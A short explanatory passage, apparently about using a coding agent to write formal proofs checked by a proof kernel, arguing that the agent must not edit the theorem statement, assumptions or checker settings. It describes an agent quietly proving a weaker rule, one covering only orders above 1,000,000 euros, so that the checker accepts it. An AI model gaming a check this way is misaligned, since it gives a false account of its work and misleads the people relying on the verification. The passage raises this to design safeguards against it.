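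The company can let its coding agent write the proof, since the kernel will reject a wrong one. But the agent must not be able to edit the statement being proved, the assumptions or the checker's settings. Otherwise, an agent that can't prove the rule might prove a weaker one, such as a rule that covers only orders above 1,000,000 euros, and the checker would accept it.
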